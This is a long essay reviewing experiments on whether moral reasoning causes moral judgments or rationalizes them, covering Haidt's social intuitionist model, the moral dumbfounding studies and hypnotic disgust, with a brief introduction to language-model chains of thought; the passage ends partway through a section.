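# Does moral reasoning cause moral judgments or rationalize them? The human experiments, and what carries over to language models

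## Two accounts of moral judgment, and how an experiment could tell them apart

Most people who condemn an act can say why. Moral psychologists have long disagreed about whether those reasons produced the condemnation or were found afterwards to defend it. Researchers have recently asked the same question about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because many of these models write out reasoning before they answer.

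Dana hears over lunch that a colleague, Robert, told half the office about a friend's illness after promising to keep it to himself. She says that was wrong of him, and when someone asks why, she answers that he broke a promise. Her words would be the same in each of three cases. She may have noticed the promise, recalled that promises bind, and concluded that Robert did wrong, in which case her answer is a true report of how she reached her judgment. She may instead have disapproved immediately, perhaps because she never liked Robert, and found the promise only when she needed something to say. Or both accounts may be true, if she disapproved immediately because she had decided years ago, after a friend betrayed her own confidence, that promises of this kind matter.

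Dana's verdict that Robert did wrong is a moral judgment. A moral intuition is a verdict that comes to mind quickly, without awareness of the steps that led to it. Moral reasoning is conscious, stepwise thinking about reasons for or against a verdict, and deliberation is moral reasoning that takes place before the final answer or action. Post hoc reasoning takes place after the verdict, usually to support it. Rationalization means offering reasons that did not produce the verdict, and confabulation means sincerely giving a false account of why one judged or chose as one did. Post hoc reasoning is not always rationalization. If Dana's jolt was a reaction to the broken promise, then the reason she worked out afterwards is also the one that produced her verdict.

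### Kohlberg and the reasoning view

For much of the later twentieth century, the dominant view in psychology was that reasoning produces moral judgments. Its leading figure, the developmental psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, interviewed children and adults about dilemmas with competing moral claims. In the best known, a man named Heinz must decide whether to break into a druggist's shop to steal a drug that may save his dying wife. In the ways people resolved these dilemmas, Kohlberg found a progression through six levels of increasing sophistication. Children start by judging acts by whether the results are good or bad for them. As they learn to see a situation from other people's positions, which Kohlberg called role-taking, they move on to conventional and then postconventional reasoning.

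Kohlberg accepted that emotions enter into moral decisions but insisted that "the moral channeling mechanisms themselves are cognitive". The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt quotes this in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the best-known attack on Kohlberg's view. Kohlberg meant conscious thinking, the kind a person does in words. A theory in which unconscious processes apply moral rules would be much harder to tell apart from Haidt's.

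When an interviewer asks for a verdict and then a justification, the two will agree whichever one caused the other. Haidt illustrates this with a 1991 study by Elliot Turiel, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Cecilia Wainryb, who asked young adults about abortion, homosexuality, pornography and incest. People who judged these acts wrong also cited harmful consequences, and people who did not generally cited none. Turiel and his colleagues concluded that factual beliefs shape the verdicts, so someone who thinks life begins at conception will oppose abortion. Haidt replies that a gut feeling against abortion could just as well produce the belief that life begins at conception.

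Haidt's own earlier work partly shares this difficulty. In 1993 he, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias gave Americans and Brazilians stories about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog. Most participants agreed that nobody was hurt and still usually called the acts wrong. Their answers about whether watching the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their claims about harm did. This is evidence against the idea that every condemnation rests on a calculation of harm. It is weaker evidence that the feeling came first, because concluding that an act is wrong may itself cause a person to be bothered by it.

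### Haidt's four reasons for doubt

Haidt's central claim is that quick intuitions cause moral judgments and that slow reasoning follows when someone needs it. He is describing how people judge and makes no claim about how they ought to. He gives four reasons to doubt that reasoning usually causes moral judgments.

One is the speed and reach of automatic evaluation. Emotionally loaded words or faces, flashed too briefly for people to notice, change how long people take to evaluate whatever appears next, and the effect shows up within a quarter of a second. People who watch five seconds of a stranger's behaviour form almost the same impression as people who watch for much longer. Haidt thinks people reach moral verdicts in the same way, and that researchers missed this because they were studying the reasoning.

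Haidt also argues that people reason about morality like a lawyer defending a client. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, students with strong opinions on the death penalty read research on both sides. They accepted the studies that supported their view and criticized the rest. Haidt grants that people can reason even-handedly when they have time, spare mental capacity, a wish to be accurate, no earlier judgment to defend and nothing social at stake. He adds that a laboratory study with hypothetical, unemotional dilemmas may create these conditions, in which case it would show more reasoning than people do in ordinary life.

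People also invent explanations easily. In split-brain patients, whose two hemispheres cannot communicate normally, the right hemisphere can direct an action by the left hand, and the verbal left hemisphere promptly makes up a story to explain it. Haidt suspects that moral justifications often have a similar origin, with people drawing on a stock of reasons that their culture accepts. In his best moral example, young children may say that an act is wrong "because she'll get punished", yet Turiel found that they also call hitting and hair-pulling wrong when nobody punishes them. So the threat of punishment cannot be the basis for their judgment, even when they cite it.

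The last reason is about conduct. Scores on moral reasoning interviews correlate with good behaviour, but they also correlate with IQ, and Haidt considers the link with behaviour weak and inconsistent once intelligence is taken into account. Psychopaths know the rules and the harm they do, but do not care. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the bridge of the nose, keep their knowledge of moral rules but lose much of their emotional responsiveness and make disastrous real-life decisions. This reason is the least helpful of the four for deciding whether reasoning causes moral judgments, because Haidt reports that the same patients still handle hypothetical moral dilemmas normally. Their loss of feeling seems to have damaged their conduct far more than their judgments.

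Haidt acknowledges that much of this evidence comes from outside the moral domain, and he offers his model as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact.

### The six links

The social intuitionist model, as Haidt calls it, consists of six links between one person's intuitions, verdicts and reasoning and those of other people.

| Link | What happens | How common, according to Haidt |
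|---|---|---|
| 1. Intuitive judgment | An intuition arises and the verdict appears in consciousness without effort | The normal source of moral judgments |
| 2. Post hoc reasoning | The person looks for arguments that support the verdict | Common, especially when someone asks for a justification |
| 3. Reasoned persuasion | The person voices those arguments, which may prompt new intuitions in a listener | Part of the core of the model, though arguments rarely persuade people who already feel strongly |
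| 4. Social persuasion | The bare fact that friends or allies hold a verdict shifts the listener's own | Common |
| 5. Reasoned judgment | The person reasons to a verdict by force of logic, against the first intuition | Rare; mainly when the intuition is weak and mental capacity is plentiful |
| 6. Private reflection | Thinking about the case, often from another person's position, calls up a competing intuition | Less frequent than links 1 to 4 |

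Kohlberg's tradition focuses on reasoned judgment and private reflection. Haidt accepts that both happen but expects them mainly among philosophers and people who enjoy thinking hard, and in formal interviews where a stranger challenges every answer. He thinks that even someone who reasons her way past a strong intuition will usually still feel it.

Summaries of Haidt tend to leave out the links between people. Suppose a friend of Robert's at the lunch table explains that the sick woman was afraid to tell her manager, and that Robert spoke up so that someone would cover her shifts. Dana now pictures a man trying to help, and feels differently about him. On Haidt's account, the argument worked by triggering a new intuition, and its logic did little by itself. Dana may reply, Robert's friend may soften in turn, and the exchange can repeat several times. Haidt expects their views to move closer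 if at least one of them began without a strong feeling, but he expects each to hold their view more firmly if both began with strong and opposite feelings, as in a quarrel over abortion.

So showing that a good argument changes people's moral judgments does not refute Haidt. His opponents need something more specific, such as evidence that people change their minds through private reflection, or that an argument persuades them through its logic without changing their intuitions. The second would be very hard to show, because nobody has a clean way to observe whether the argument worked by producing a new intuition.

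### The exchange from 2003 to 2006

Herbert Saltzstein and Tziporah Kasachkoff objected in 2004 that Haidt's model leaves no role for reasoning, reduces social influence to compliance and ignores how children develop. Haidt denied all three charges in his reply, *The emotional dog gets mistaken for a possum*, and said that his critics were attacking a stripped-down version of the model. He is right about the text of his 2001 paper, which gives reasoning a place in four of the model's six links, says that other people's verdicts often change what a person privately believes, and discusses at length how culture shapes children's intuitions. He did concede that he and his critics really disagreed about how much moral reasoning people do and of what kind, and about whether moral knowledge starts from innate ideas or from learning and reasoning.

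Another objection is that reasoning may influence moral judgments earlier, by shaping the intuitions behind them. Pizarro and Bloom (2003), in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*, argue that a person's past reasoning helps shape her present intuitions. People can change how they construe a situation. For example, a teacher who is angry at a student for missing an exam becomes sympathetic after learning of a death in the student's family. People also choose what to expose themselves to, which may affect their intuitions. Students who took a course on racism with an African American professor showed less negative automatic attitudes toward African Americans afterwards. People also deliberate over questions that prompt no immediate intuition, such as how much to give to charity or whether to support stem cell research.

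Pizarro and Bloom's evidence is more suggestive than direct. Automatic attitudes toward a group are not judgments about whether an act is wrong. People who agonize over abortion or charity are deliberating, but this doesn't show whether the deliberation decided the outcome, which is the same gap Haidt found in Turiel's interviews. Pizarro and Bloom also accept that Haidt's model does not rule out the processes they describe; in their words, it allows "virtually all conceivable relationships" among its parts. They dispute how important those processes are. A person may reason about stem cells once and react automatically from then on, so deliberation can be rare and still decisive.

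Haidt answered them the same year in a short reply, *The Emotional Dog Does Learn New Tricks*, but kept his main claim. On *Moral Psychology*, a web page that summarizes his research, he still writes that reasoning affects judgment "primarily in between people". In *Moral Psychology Must Not Be Based on Faith and Hope* (2010), he rejected the psychologist Darcia Narvaez's proposal to treat reasoning and intuition as equal partners, writing that the partnership is far from equal.

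Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, supports this point with experiments on stereotyping, one of Haidt's own examples of automatic judgment. In a 1994 study by Erik Thompson and colleagues, participants who had just seen words for positive or negative traits attributed those traits to a person they were evaluating. Participants motivated to be accurate did not, unless they also had to rehearse digits. A distracting task interferes with effortful thinking but not with automatic processes, so Fine concludes that the motivated participants had used effortful thinking to correct their first reaction before forming a final impression. She also cites brain-imaging work by Joshua Greene and colleagues, according to which controlled reasoning can overrule an emotional response to a hard dilemma.

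Fine then argues that such control can become automatic. Margo Monteith and Corrine Voils asked people low in prejudice to rate jokes, some of them racist. Those who admitted that their reactions fell short of their own standards rated the racist jokes more favourably when they were distracted. Those who reported no such shortfall disliked the jokes equally whether or not they were distracted. Fine suggests that this second group's unprejudiced reactions may have become habitual, but the comparison cannot rule out that these people never had the unwanted reaction in the first place. The experiments also measure impressions of people and ratings of jokes, so applying the results to moral judgments requires extrapolation, as Fine acknowledges.

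Her remaining argument is a logical one, and I think it is the one that has lasted.

 

Studies in which people misreport the causes of their behaviour show that some reasons are invented after the fact, but they cannot show that moral reasons in general are. If conscious reasoning did produce a verdict, whether a moment ago or years before, a person who cites that reasoning is correct about the cause.

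None of this makes the verdicts rational. The philosopher Levy (2006) accepts that people can deliberately bring their automatic judgments into line with their considered ones, but notes that Haidt's doubts seem to apply equally to the considered ones. Dana may have trained herself to react to broken promises because of a conviction that was itself only a feeling. Levy defends moral reasoning as a communal activity, in which people produce moral knowledge by debate and pass it on. In *SIM and the city*, a review of the dispute, Clarke finds Haidt's case plausible but not yet decisive, and calls for more experiments.

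### Four questions for an experiment

Both sides agree that reasoning sometimes causes judgment and sometimes follows it, so a single yes-or-no test cannot settle the dispute. Four narrower questions are easier to test.

1. Does the reasoning come before the verdict? An experimenter can ask for a verdict at once and again after time to think, or give people a distracting task that leaves little capacity for reasoning.
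2. Do the stated reasons match what moved the verdict? Here the experimenter secretly varies one feature of the case or the setting, and checks whether verdicts shift and whether anyone mentions the feature.
3. Does changing the reasons change the verdict? The experimenter can remove the ground a person cites, or offer a counterargument.
4. Do reasons given now shape later verdicts? This takes a second session, with the same case or a similar one.

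Answering no to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. If Dana condemns Robert before she has reasoned, her stated reason may still be accurate, because the broken promise may be what triggered her intuition. If she deliberates for ten minutes first, her dislike of Robert may influence every step, so that her reasoning comes before the verdict but the reason she gives isn't the real cause. She may cite the promise when the real cause was dislike, yet stop condemning him when she learns there was no promise, because she is uncomfortable condemning him without a reason. Or the promise may have influenced her verdict, but she would still condemn him without it because she also thinks gossiping about illness is wrong.

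The question about later verdicts depends least on the others. Dana could invent her reason on the spot, be mistaken about her motives and refuse to change her mind under argument, and still leave the table committed to the principle that people should keep promises about other people's health. If a friend she adores did what Robert did a month later, she might condemn the friend because of that principle, even though it had no part in her verdict on Robert.

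The review article *Moral judgment as information processing* splits Haidt's thesis into a negative claim, that reasoning usually follows the verdict, and a positive claim, that intuitions or emotional responses directly cause it. If "intuition" means a feeling, evidence for the negative claim does not establish the positive one, because a person could also reach a verdict before any conscious reasoning by quickly and unconsciously applying a rule about promises. The review adds that most evidence for Haidt's model comes from studies of purity violations such as taboo sex, which is a narrow base for a theory of all moral judgment.

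Asking people for reasons can temporarily change their attitudes, as Haidt points out, so an interview may alter what it measures. The usual remedy is a comparison group that gives verdicts without explaining them.

### Chains of thought

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and it computes each one from all the text before it, including the question and whatever it has already written. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer or action. Because the model uses that reasoning to compute its answer, the reasoning can affect the answer, whereas Dana's explanation at lunch came after she had voiced her verdict and so could not affect it.

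A language model's written reasoning need not determine its answer, however, even though the reasoning comes first. The model computes its answer from the question as well as the reasoning, and its internal processing of the question may favour one answer before it writes any reasoning. If the answer is already fixed at that point, an experimenter who cut or altered the reasoning would get the same answer. A cue in the question, such as a hint about which option the user prefers, may also change the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it correctly reports what produced the model's answer.

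## The sibling incest story and people who cannot say why it is wrong

Haidt's 2001 paper opens with a story that is the best-known evidence for his account. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on summer vacation from college, are staying alone in a cabin near a French beach and decide it would be interesting and fun to make love. Julie already takes birth control pills, and Mark also uses a condom. They both enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep the night a secret, which makes them feel closer to each other. Haidt then asks whether it was OK for them to make love.

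Haidt and his colleagues wrote the story so that the usual reasons for condemning incest would not apply. The siblings use two forms of contraception, which makes inbreeding very unlikely. Their relationship improves, and because nobody else knows, it is hard to argue that the family suffers. According to Haidt, most people immediately say that the siblings did wrong, then bring up inbreeding or harm to the relationship or family and find that none of these reasons fits. Many end by saying something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

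Haidt uses the term moral dumbfounding for when people hold to a moral verdict while admitting, or showing, that they have no reason for it. He argues from this that reasons do not produce verdicts, because if they did, people who had lost all their reasons should change their minds, or at least hesitate. In an interview with the philosopher Sommers (2005) for *The Believer*, Haidt concluded that knowing that something is wrong and explaining why are "completely separate processes".

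### The interviews of 2000

The evidence comes from interviews with 30 or 31 undergraduates at the University of Virginia (later papers disagree about the number), reported in *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000). The students judged the Julie and Mark story and another about a woman who works in a pathology lab and takes home a piece of a donated corpse to cook and eat. For comparison, they also judged Kohlberg's Heinz dilemma, which has real interests to argue about on both sides.

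The interviewer argued against each student's verdict. If a student condemned the siblings, the interviewer mainly replied that nobody had been harmed and that an act is not wrong just because it is disgusting. The researchers also tried a version with no moral content, in which they dipped a sterilized cockroach into juice, invited the student to drink it, and argued with anyone who refused.

At first 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32% did. Students defended their verdicts better on the Heinz dilemma than on the two taboo stories, where they more often admitted to having no reason or fell back on statements such as "it's just wrong". Murphy, the honours student who conducted the interviews, described some students as "comfortably dumbfounded" because they said with complete poise that they could not explain their verdict.

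Haidt had seen similar answers before. Some participants in his 1993 study of harmless but offensive acts explained their judgments by saying that it is wrong to eat your dog, or that you are not supposed to cut up the flag. In a 2001 study with Matthew Hersh, conservatives discussing sexual morality more often than liberals stuttered, said "I don't know" or admitted that they could not explain themselves. According to Haidt, the differences between the two groups were largest on homosexuality and much smaller on consensual incest.

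No journal ever published the 2000 study. Lund University's psychology department issued it as a 29-page report, and Haidt's web page still listed it as an unpublished manuscript in 2010. In his doctoral thesis on dumbfounding, *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, the psychologist Cillian McHugh (2018) points out a more serious problem: the paper never reports how many students were dumbfounded. It counts admissions of having no reason and describes various signs of confusion, but doesn't specify which of them make a person dumbfounded. Critics have put the figure at 68%, based on the share who did not judge the incest "OK" by the end, but that would include anyone who still had a reason.

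### Did anyone believe that no harm was done?

The interviewer's argument works only if the student accepts that the siblings came to no harm. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that most people do not accept this. Most people think that sex between siblings damages families, so they may not believe a story in which everything turns out well.

They first asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable the story's assurances were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret, rating this 83 on average. The average was 37 for the promise never to do it again, 25 for the claim that sex would not harm the relationship, and 20 for the claim that it would have no bad consequences for them or those close to them. Every student rated at least one assurance below 41. The students did not have to judge the siblings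 first, so they were not defending a verdict they had already given, although they may well have formed one while reading.

Haidt could answer that the interviewer's arguments are meant to remove such doubts. So Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 other undergraduates as the 2000 study did, and 21 of them said that the siblings' act was not OK. These students could choose from a printed list of five reasons that mentioned harm, two of which were that the act *could have* harmed the siblings or people close to them. They could also add their own reasons or choose a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt that the act was wrong. The interviewer then reminded them of the contraception, the secrecy and the lack of regrets, told them it was a given that no harm had occurred or would occur, and asked again.

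None of the 21 students changed their verdict, but they abandoned most of their reasons. The average number of printed reasons a student cited fell from about two to 0.3. Fifteen students chose the statement that they had no strong reason, two of them before hearing the counterargument. Yet all 21 then said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences, and 19 could not believe the relationship would be unharmed.

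Many students also gave up reasons that the argument did not refute. A drunk driver who gets home safely can still be condemned for risking lives, and in the same way "it could have harmed them" is still a valid objection when no harm occurred. Ten students had objected that the act broke a moral rule, which has nothing to do with harm, yet seven of them later said they had no strong reason. When the researchers pointed out these inconsistencies, every student concerned agreed that they had no good ground for withdrawing their reasons. About a third could not explain why they had done it. Most of the others said they had felt pressured or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible. Royzman and colleagues compare the students' statements that they had no reason to false confessions.

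This is strong evidence against the interview method, because people who had reasons behaved in the same way that Haidt had taken to show a lack of reasons. The evidence that those reasons produced the verdict is weaker. Five of the seven students who said that the siblings' act was OK also doubted that it was harmless, so expecting harm did not always lead people to condemn the act.

### One person in 53

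Royzman and colleagues then tried to count the people who were truly dumbfounded. They surveyed 53 undergraduates in sessions weeks apart, so that one answer would be less likely to influence the next. In the first survey, 68% said that the siblings' act was not OK. Four weeks later, 42% chose the principle that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody is harmed, rather than only if someone is. In the same survey, a majority doubted each of the story's assurances.

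On this approach, a student had no reason to condemn the siblings only if she believed that no harm was done and that harmless acts are not wrong. Fourteen of the 53 students met both conditions, and only four of those had said that the act was not OK. The researchers interviewed the four, showed them their answers and invited them to reconsider. One withdrew her verdict, and another withdrew her endorsement of the principle. A third explained that he had answered "not OK" only to report what society thinks. The fourth admitted the inconsistency but did not resolve it, so only one of the 53 students counted as dumbfounded.

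Haidt attributes the verdict to a flash of revulsion, so the researchers also asked students how nauseated the story made them. Students who felt more disgust were more likely to condemn the siblings, but disgust was no longer a statistically significant predictor once the analysis included doubts about the relationship. When the researchers entered all their measures at once, only those doubts and conservative politics significantly predicted the verdict. A sample of 53 is small for an analysis with so many measures, so the result does not rule out a modest effect of disgust.

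The figure of one in 53 understates how common dumbfounding was, because most of the 53 had a reason to condemn the act and so could not have qualified. Haidt's theory concerns what people do without reasons. Of the 14 people who had none, four (29%) had at first condemned the siblings, compared with about 82% of the other 39. A theory that reasons produce verdicts would predict this difference, but some people condemned the act without a reason.

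The interviews with the four students are also open to the objection that Royzman and colleagues raised against Haidt. McHugh and his co-authors point out that telling people their answers conflict and inviting them to revise puts pressure on them to look consistent. They add that four in 53 is significantly more than zero while one in 53 is not, so the claim that dumbfounding hardly exists depends on what happened in those interviews. They conclude only that social pressure can influence whether people appear dumbfounded, not that it explains dumbfounding. Butterfill's lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* raise a different problem. The 2000 study compared harmless taboo stories with a dilemma about real harm to test the prediction that the stories would produce more dumbfounding. Royzman and colleagues used only the Julie and Mark story, so they did not test that prediction.

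### What counts as a reason

Several other writers think that supposedly dumbfounded people have reasons. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson argues that the real objection to the siblings is that they took a reckless risk with their relationship, and that contraception distracts from this. He says that the woman in the pathology lab did something that would make people less willing to donate their bodies if they found out about it. He thinks participants who fall silent have given up arguing with someone in authority. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) defends the same view and tests it with experiments. McHugh and his co-authors also list Guglielmo (2018) among the theoretical critics, who mainly argue that people judge by reasons or principles, such as a principle against harm, even in the taboo stories.

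People may have reasons other than harm for condemning the incest. Royzman and colleagues argue that the experimenters in the 2000 study discarded legitimate reasons because they did not share them. In Royzman's own survey, 20 students explained their verdicts with statements such as "Incest is fundamentally wrong", a kind of statement Haidt had classed as unsupported. Four weeks later, these students were more likely to choose the principle that breaking a moral norm is wrong even when nobody is harmed. So people who say "it's just wrong" may be clumsily stating a principle they hold.

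Haidt's later work makes this objection harder to dismiss. In his moral foundations theory, many people, especially outside liberal Western circles, treat purity as a moral value alongside harm and fairness. He measures that value partly by asking people whether they agree that people should not do disgusting things even if no one is harmed. Someone who agrees has a reason to condemn Julie and Mark. When the interviewer in the 2000 study told participants that disgust does not make an act wrong, the interviewer was asking such a person to set that reason aside.

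Royzman and colleagues also gave 26 students Haidt's story about a woman who cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. Only 27% called this morally wrong, and they cited respect for the nation's history or for what the flag stands for. The people most likely to condemn a harmless act may therefore be those who can give the most reasons against it. If so, true dumbfounding would be hard to find, because a dumbfounded person would have to condemn an act that none of her own principles forbids.

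### McHugh's measures

For nearly two decades, almost everything psychologists wrote about dumbfounding rested on the 2000 study. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) repeated the interviews, then moved the task to a computer so they could test more people. They distinguished two signs of dumbfounding: admitting that one has no reason, and making an unsupported declaration such as "it's just wrong".

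The measured rates depend heavily on which of these signs researchers count. In the first computer study, participants could select an unsupported declaration, and many did so for every story. In the next two studies (3a with college students and 3b with people recruited through the online marketplace MTurk), the researchers replaced that option with an admission of having no reason, and the rates fell. They also let people answer in their own words, and counted unsupported declarations in those answers separately.

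| Study | What counted as dumbfounded | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Haidt's interviews, 2000 | Had not accepted the siblings' act by the end (the critics' calculation) | 68% |
| Royzman and colleagues, interviews | Condemned the act and chose "no strong reason" | 15 of 21 |
| Royzman and colleagues, surveys | Condemned the act with no available reason, and held out in a further interview | 1 of 53 |
| McHugh and colleagues, 2017 interviews | Admitted having no reason; made an unsupported declaration | 17%; 9% |
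| McHugh and colleagues, 2017, Study 3a | Admitted having no reason; the same plus unsupported declarations | 20%; 32% |
| McHugh and colleagues, 2017, Study 3b | Admitted having no reason; the same plus unsupported declarations | 16%; 24% |

Most of the spread in the table comes from disagreement about what to count. The lower figures from McHugh's studies are easier to defend, because the higher ones include unsupported declarations, and critics such as Royzman deny that these show a lack of reasons. Even participants who admit to having no reasons may still have some. In Royzman's interviews, people who chose a similar statement turned out to believe the siblings would come to harm. Butterfill regards the 2017 interviews as a successful replication but has doubts about the computer studies, where participants may have been rushing through the questions. The gap between the taboo stories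 and the dilemmas about real harm was also clearer in the interviews than in Studies 3a and 3b.

### Testing whether a principle guided the verdict

Royzman and colleagues did not count people as dumbfounded if they endorsed a reason the researchers showed them. McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), object that people will endorse an available reason for a verdict whether or not it had anything to do with the verdict. Under the stricter test they propose, someone whose verdict rests on a principle should be able to state the principle and should apply it consistently to other cases.

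In McHugh and colleagues' first study, participants read the story and wrote down their reasons before seeing any list of reasons. The researchers excluded only people who had written down a reason based on harm or norms and later endorsed it. Their second study added three questions about whether participants applied the harm principle in other settings. Few participants stated the principle, endorsed it and applied it consistently. In both studies, some of the remaining participants admitted they had no reason for their verdict, and McHugh and colleagues conclude that dumbfounding is real. They later estimated that Royzman's criteria had wrongly excluded people 50% of the time, compared with less than 10% for their own.

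These estimates depend on accepting McHugh's requirements, which are open to dispute. A principle can influence a verdict even if the person fails to apply it elsewhere. Suppose Dana objects to Robert breaking his promise about a friend's illness but doesn't mind when another colleague breaks a promise to bring milk. Her principle may have exceptions she has never spelled out, or she may be inconsistent, and in either case the broken promise may still have influenced her verdict on Robert. Writing down a reason promptly is not good evidence that the reason influenced the verdict either, because on Haidt's account people are quick to find reasons for a verdict they have already reached. McHugh's requirements do still show that ticking a box is weak evidence that a principle influenced the verdict.

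### Other countries and distracted participants

Until recently, all the participants in dumbfounding studies came from Western, mostly educated and well-off populations. In *Just wrong?* (2023), McHugh, Zhang and colleagues ran the computer task in China, in India and with a mainly Middle Eastern and North African sample. Participants rated an act, then read three counterarguments, and after each one said whether they still thought the act was wrong and whether they had a reason. At the end they chose one of three answers: there was nothing wrong with the act, it was wrong but they could not think of a reason, or it was wrong and they could give a valid reason. To avoid the dispute over unsupported declarations, the researchers counted only the second answer as dumbfounding.

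All three samples showed some dumbfounding, but different stories produced it. Western participants tend to be dumbfounded most often by the incest story. The Chinese participants were dumbfounded most often by the story of a woman who eats part of a corpse, and the Indian and Middle Eastern participants by a case in which someone pushes a person off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. The trolley result is odd if dumbfounding comes from harmless taboos, because the person on the bridge dies and anyone can point that out. Participants who have just read three rebuttals may take "I can't think of a reason" to mean "I can't think of a reason the researchers haven't already answered."

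McHugh and colleagues prefer an explanation based on learning. In their example, a man gossips to a colleague about something another colleague told him in confidence, much as Robert did. The listener feels uncomfortable, changes the subject and decides to be careful around him in future. She has classed his behaviour as wrong without saying so or thinking about why, and after enough similar episodes the classification becomes automatic. People rarely discuss taboo acts, so they may learn to condemn them in this way and never acquire reasons. A rule that someone has thought through can become automatic by the same process, as Pizarro and Bloom argued.

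Other studies test how people respond when they have less mental capacity to spare. Haidt and Björklund reported in 2008 that an attention task had increased dumbfounding without changing students' verdicts, but that study also does not appear in the 2000 manuscript. The experiments in McHugh's thesis, some of which used a distracting task, produced only weak evidence for the explanations he tested. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger preregistered study with 1,686 participants. Participants under cognitive load, meaning that something else was taking up their attention, gave fewer reasons and were more often dumbfounded, but they did not change their verdicts. For the incest story alone, the study found no evidence either way, perhaps because it had too few participants to detect an effect in a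 single story.

The load result supports Haidt's view that people can hold a moral judgment without being able to give a reason for it at that moment. It also fits the view that they have reasons but need attention to recall or express them. For example, a distracted person may forget why she stopped lending money to her cousin, even if she had a good reason.

### Does a missing reason show that none was at work?

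Haidt infers what caused people's verdicts from what they can say about them. The philosopher Andrew Sneddon has objected that failing to state a reason does not show that there is none. Royzman's experiments support him in at least one way, since participants withheld reasons that they later acknowledged. The interviews also cannot rule out that earlier reasoning shaped people's intuitions, as Pizarro and Bloom think it does.

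An interviewer who asks why an act is wrong may want the reason for condemning the act or a further reason for the rule it broke. When someone asks Dana why Robert did wrong, she says that he broke a promise. If an interviewer then stipulated that nobody was hurt, that the friend never found out and that Robert felt fine about it, and asked why breaking a promise was still wrong, Dana might well say that it just is. The promise would still be her reason for condemning Robert, even though she could not give a further reason for the rule. Royzman and colleagues suspect that many participants were in this position with Julie and Mark, where the corresponding reason is simply that they are brother and sister.

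Haidt's defenders can reply that "because they're siblings" only describes the act again. McHugh's thesis likewise counts "because it's incest" as a failure to answer the question. It is hard to see what would settle this, because every justification ends somewhere and people disagree about where it may end. This disagreement accounts for the entire difference between the 20% and 32% figures in Study 3a. The lower figure is the right one for someone who thinks a moral rule can be a reason in itself.

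The students' doubts do not show that they condemned the siblings because they expected harm. Haidt's reply to Turiel applies here too. A student who condemned the siblings and four weeks later doubts that their relationship was unharmed may doubt it because she condemned them. Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward found in 2014 that people quickly perceive harm in acts that seem to have no victim, such as having sex with a corpse. Royzman and colleagues accept that some of their participants may have inferred the harm from the wrongness. They found that the students' doubts were unrelated to a general wish to look good or seem consistent, which makes the doubts more likely to be sincere, but condemning an act can also lead people to sincerely believe it was harmful. Royzman and colleagues measured how much harm people expected and did not vary it, so the surveys cannot show whether the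 expectation of harm or the condemnation came first.

Dumbfounding means having no reasons, so the source of a student's expectation of harm did not matter for the 2015 paper's narrower purpose. A student who sincerely expected harm had a reason. But Haidt's theory is about causes. He could accept every number in the paper and still say that intuition produced the verdict and the expectation of harm came afterwards to support it.

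McHugh and colleagues observe that Haidt does not clearly distinguish judgments caused by reasons from judgments caused by reasoning. A student may condemn Julie and Mark immediately because they are siblings, just as the broken promise may have triggered Dana's intuition. Royzman and McHugh disagree about whether people like this student have reasons, which is a separate question from whether they reasoned their way to the verdict. Neither the interviews nor the surveys observed people while they were reaching it.

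## Hypnotic disgust and other cases where people misreport why they judged

Researchers can check whether people's stated reasons match what caused their judgments by introducing a cause and seeing whether anyone mentions it. In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) used hypnosis to induce disgust because it let them change how people felt about an act without changing any facts about it.

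### A pang of disgust at an ordinary word

Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt recruited 64 people who responded strongly to hypnotic suggestion and hypnotized them in small groups. They told participants that they would feel "a brief pang of disgust" in the stomach whenever they read a certain word, and that they would forget this instruction until they heard a cue. The word was *take* for half of the groups and *often* for the other half. After the hypnosis, participants received a packet of short stories, supposedly for an unrelated study.

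Six of the stories described wrongdoing of some kind: sex between second cousins, a man eating his dead dog, bribery, an ambulance-chasing lawyer, shoplifting and the theft of library books. Each story had two versions with the same meaning. For example, a congressman who campaigns against corruption "will take bribes from" the tobacco lobby in one version and "is often bribed by" it in the other. Each participant read three stories with their own trigger word and three without it, and rated how wrong and how disgusting each act was on a line that the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

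Wheatley and Haidt analysed only the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction. On average, these participants rated the acts 74 for wrongness when the trigger word was present and 65 when it was absent. Their disgust ratings rose much more, from 43 to 68. Assistants also offered cookies by asking "Would you like to take a cookie?", and the people whose trigger word was *take* took about half as many as the others.

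The trigger word's effect on wrongness ratings varied a lot between stories. It raised the rating for the cousins from 43 to 68 and for the congressman from 79 to 91, the only two statistically significant differences. It made no difference to the rating for the man who ate his dog, perhaps because people found him very disgusting with or without the word.

A second experiment, in which 63 of the 94 participants forgot the hypnotic suggestion, tested whether the trigger word simply put people in a bad mood. Participants also rated something morally neutral related to each story, such as their approval of indoor shopping malls after reading about the shoplifter. The word had no significant effect on these ratings. But its effect on wrongness ratings had shrunk to about four points (the rounded averages were 70 and 73), and was significant on only one of the two statistical tests.

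### The student who scheduled discussions

The second experiment also included a story with no wrongdoing. Dan, a student council representative, schedules discussions about academic issues, and he "tries to take" or "often picks" topics that appeal to both professors and students. Wheatley and Haidt expected people to notice that their disgust made no sense here and to ignore it.

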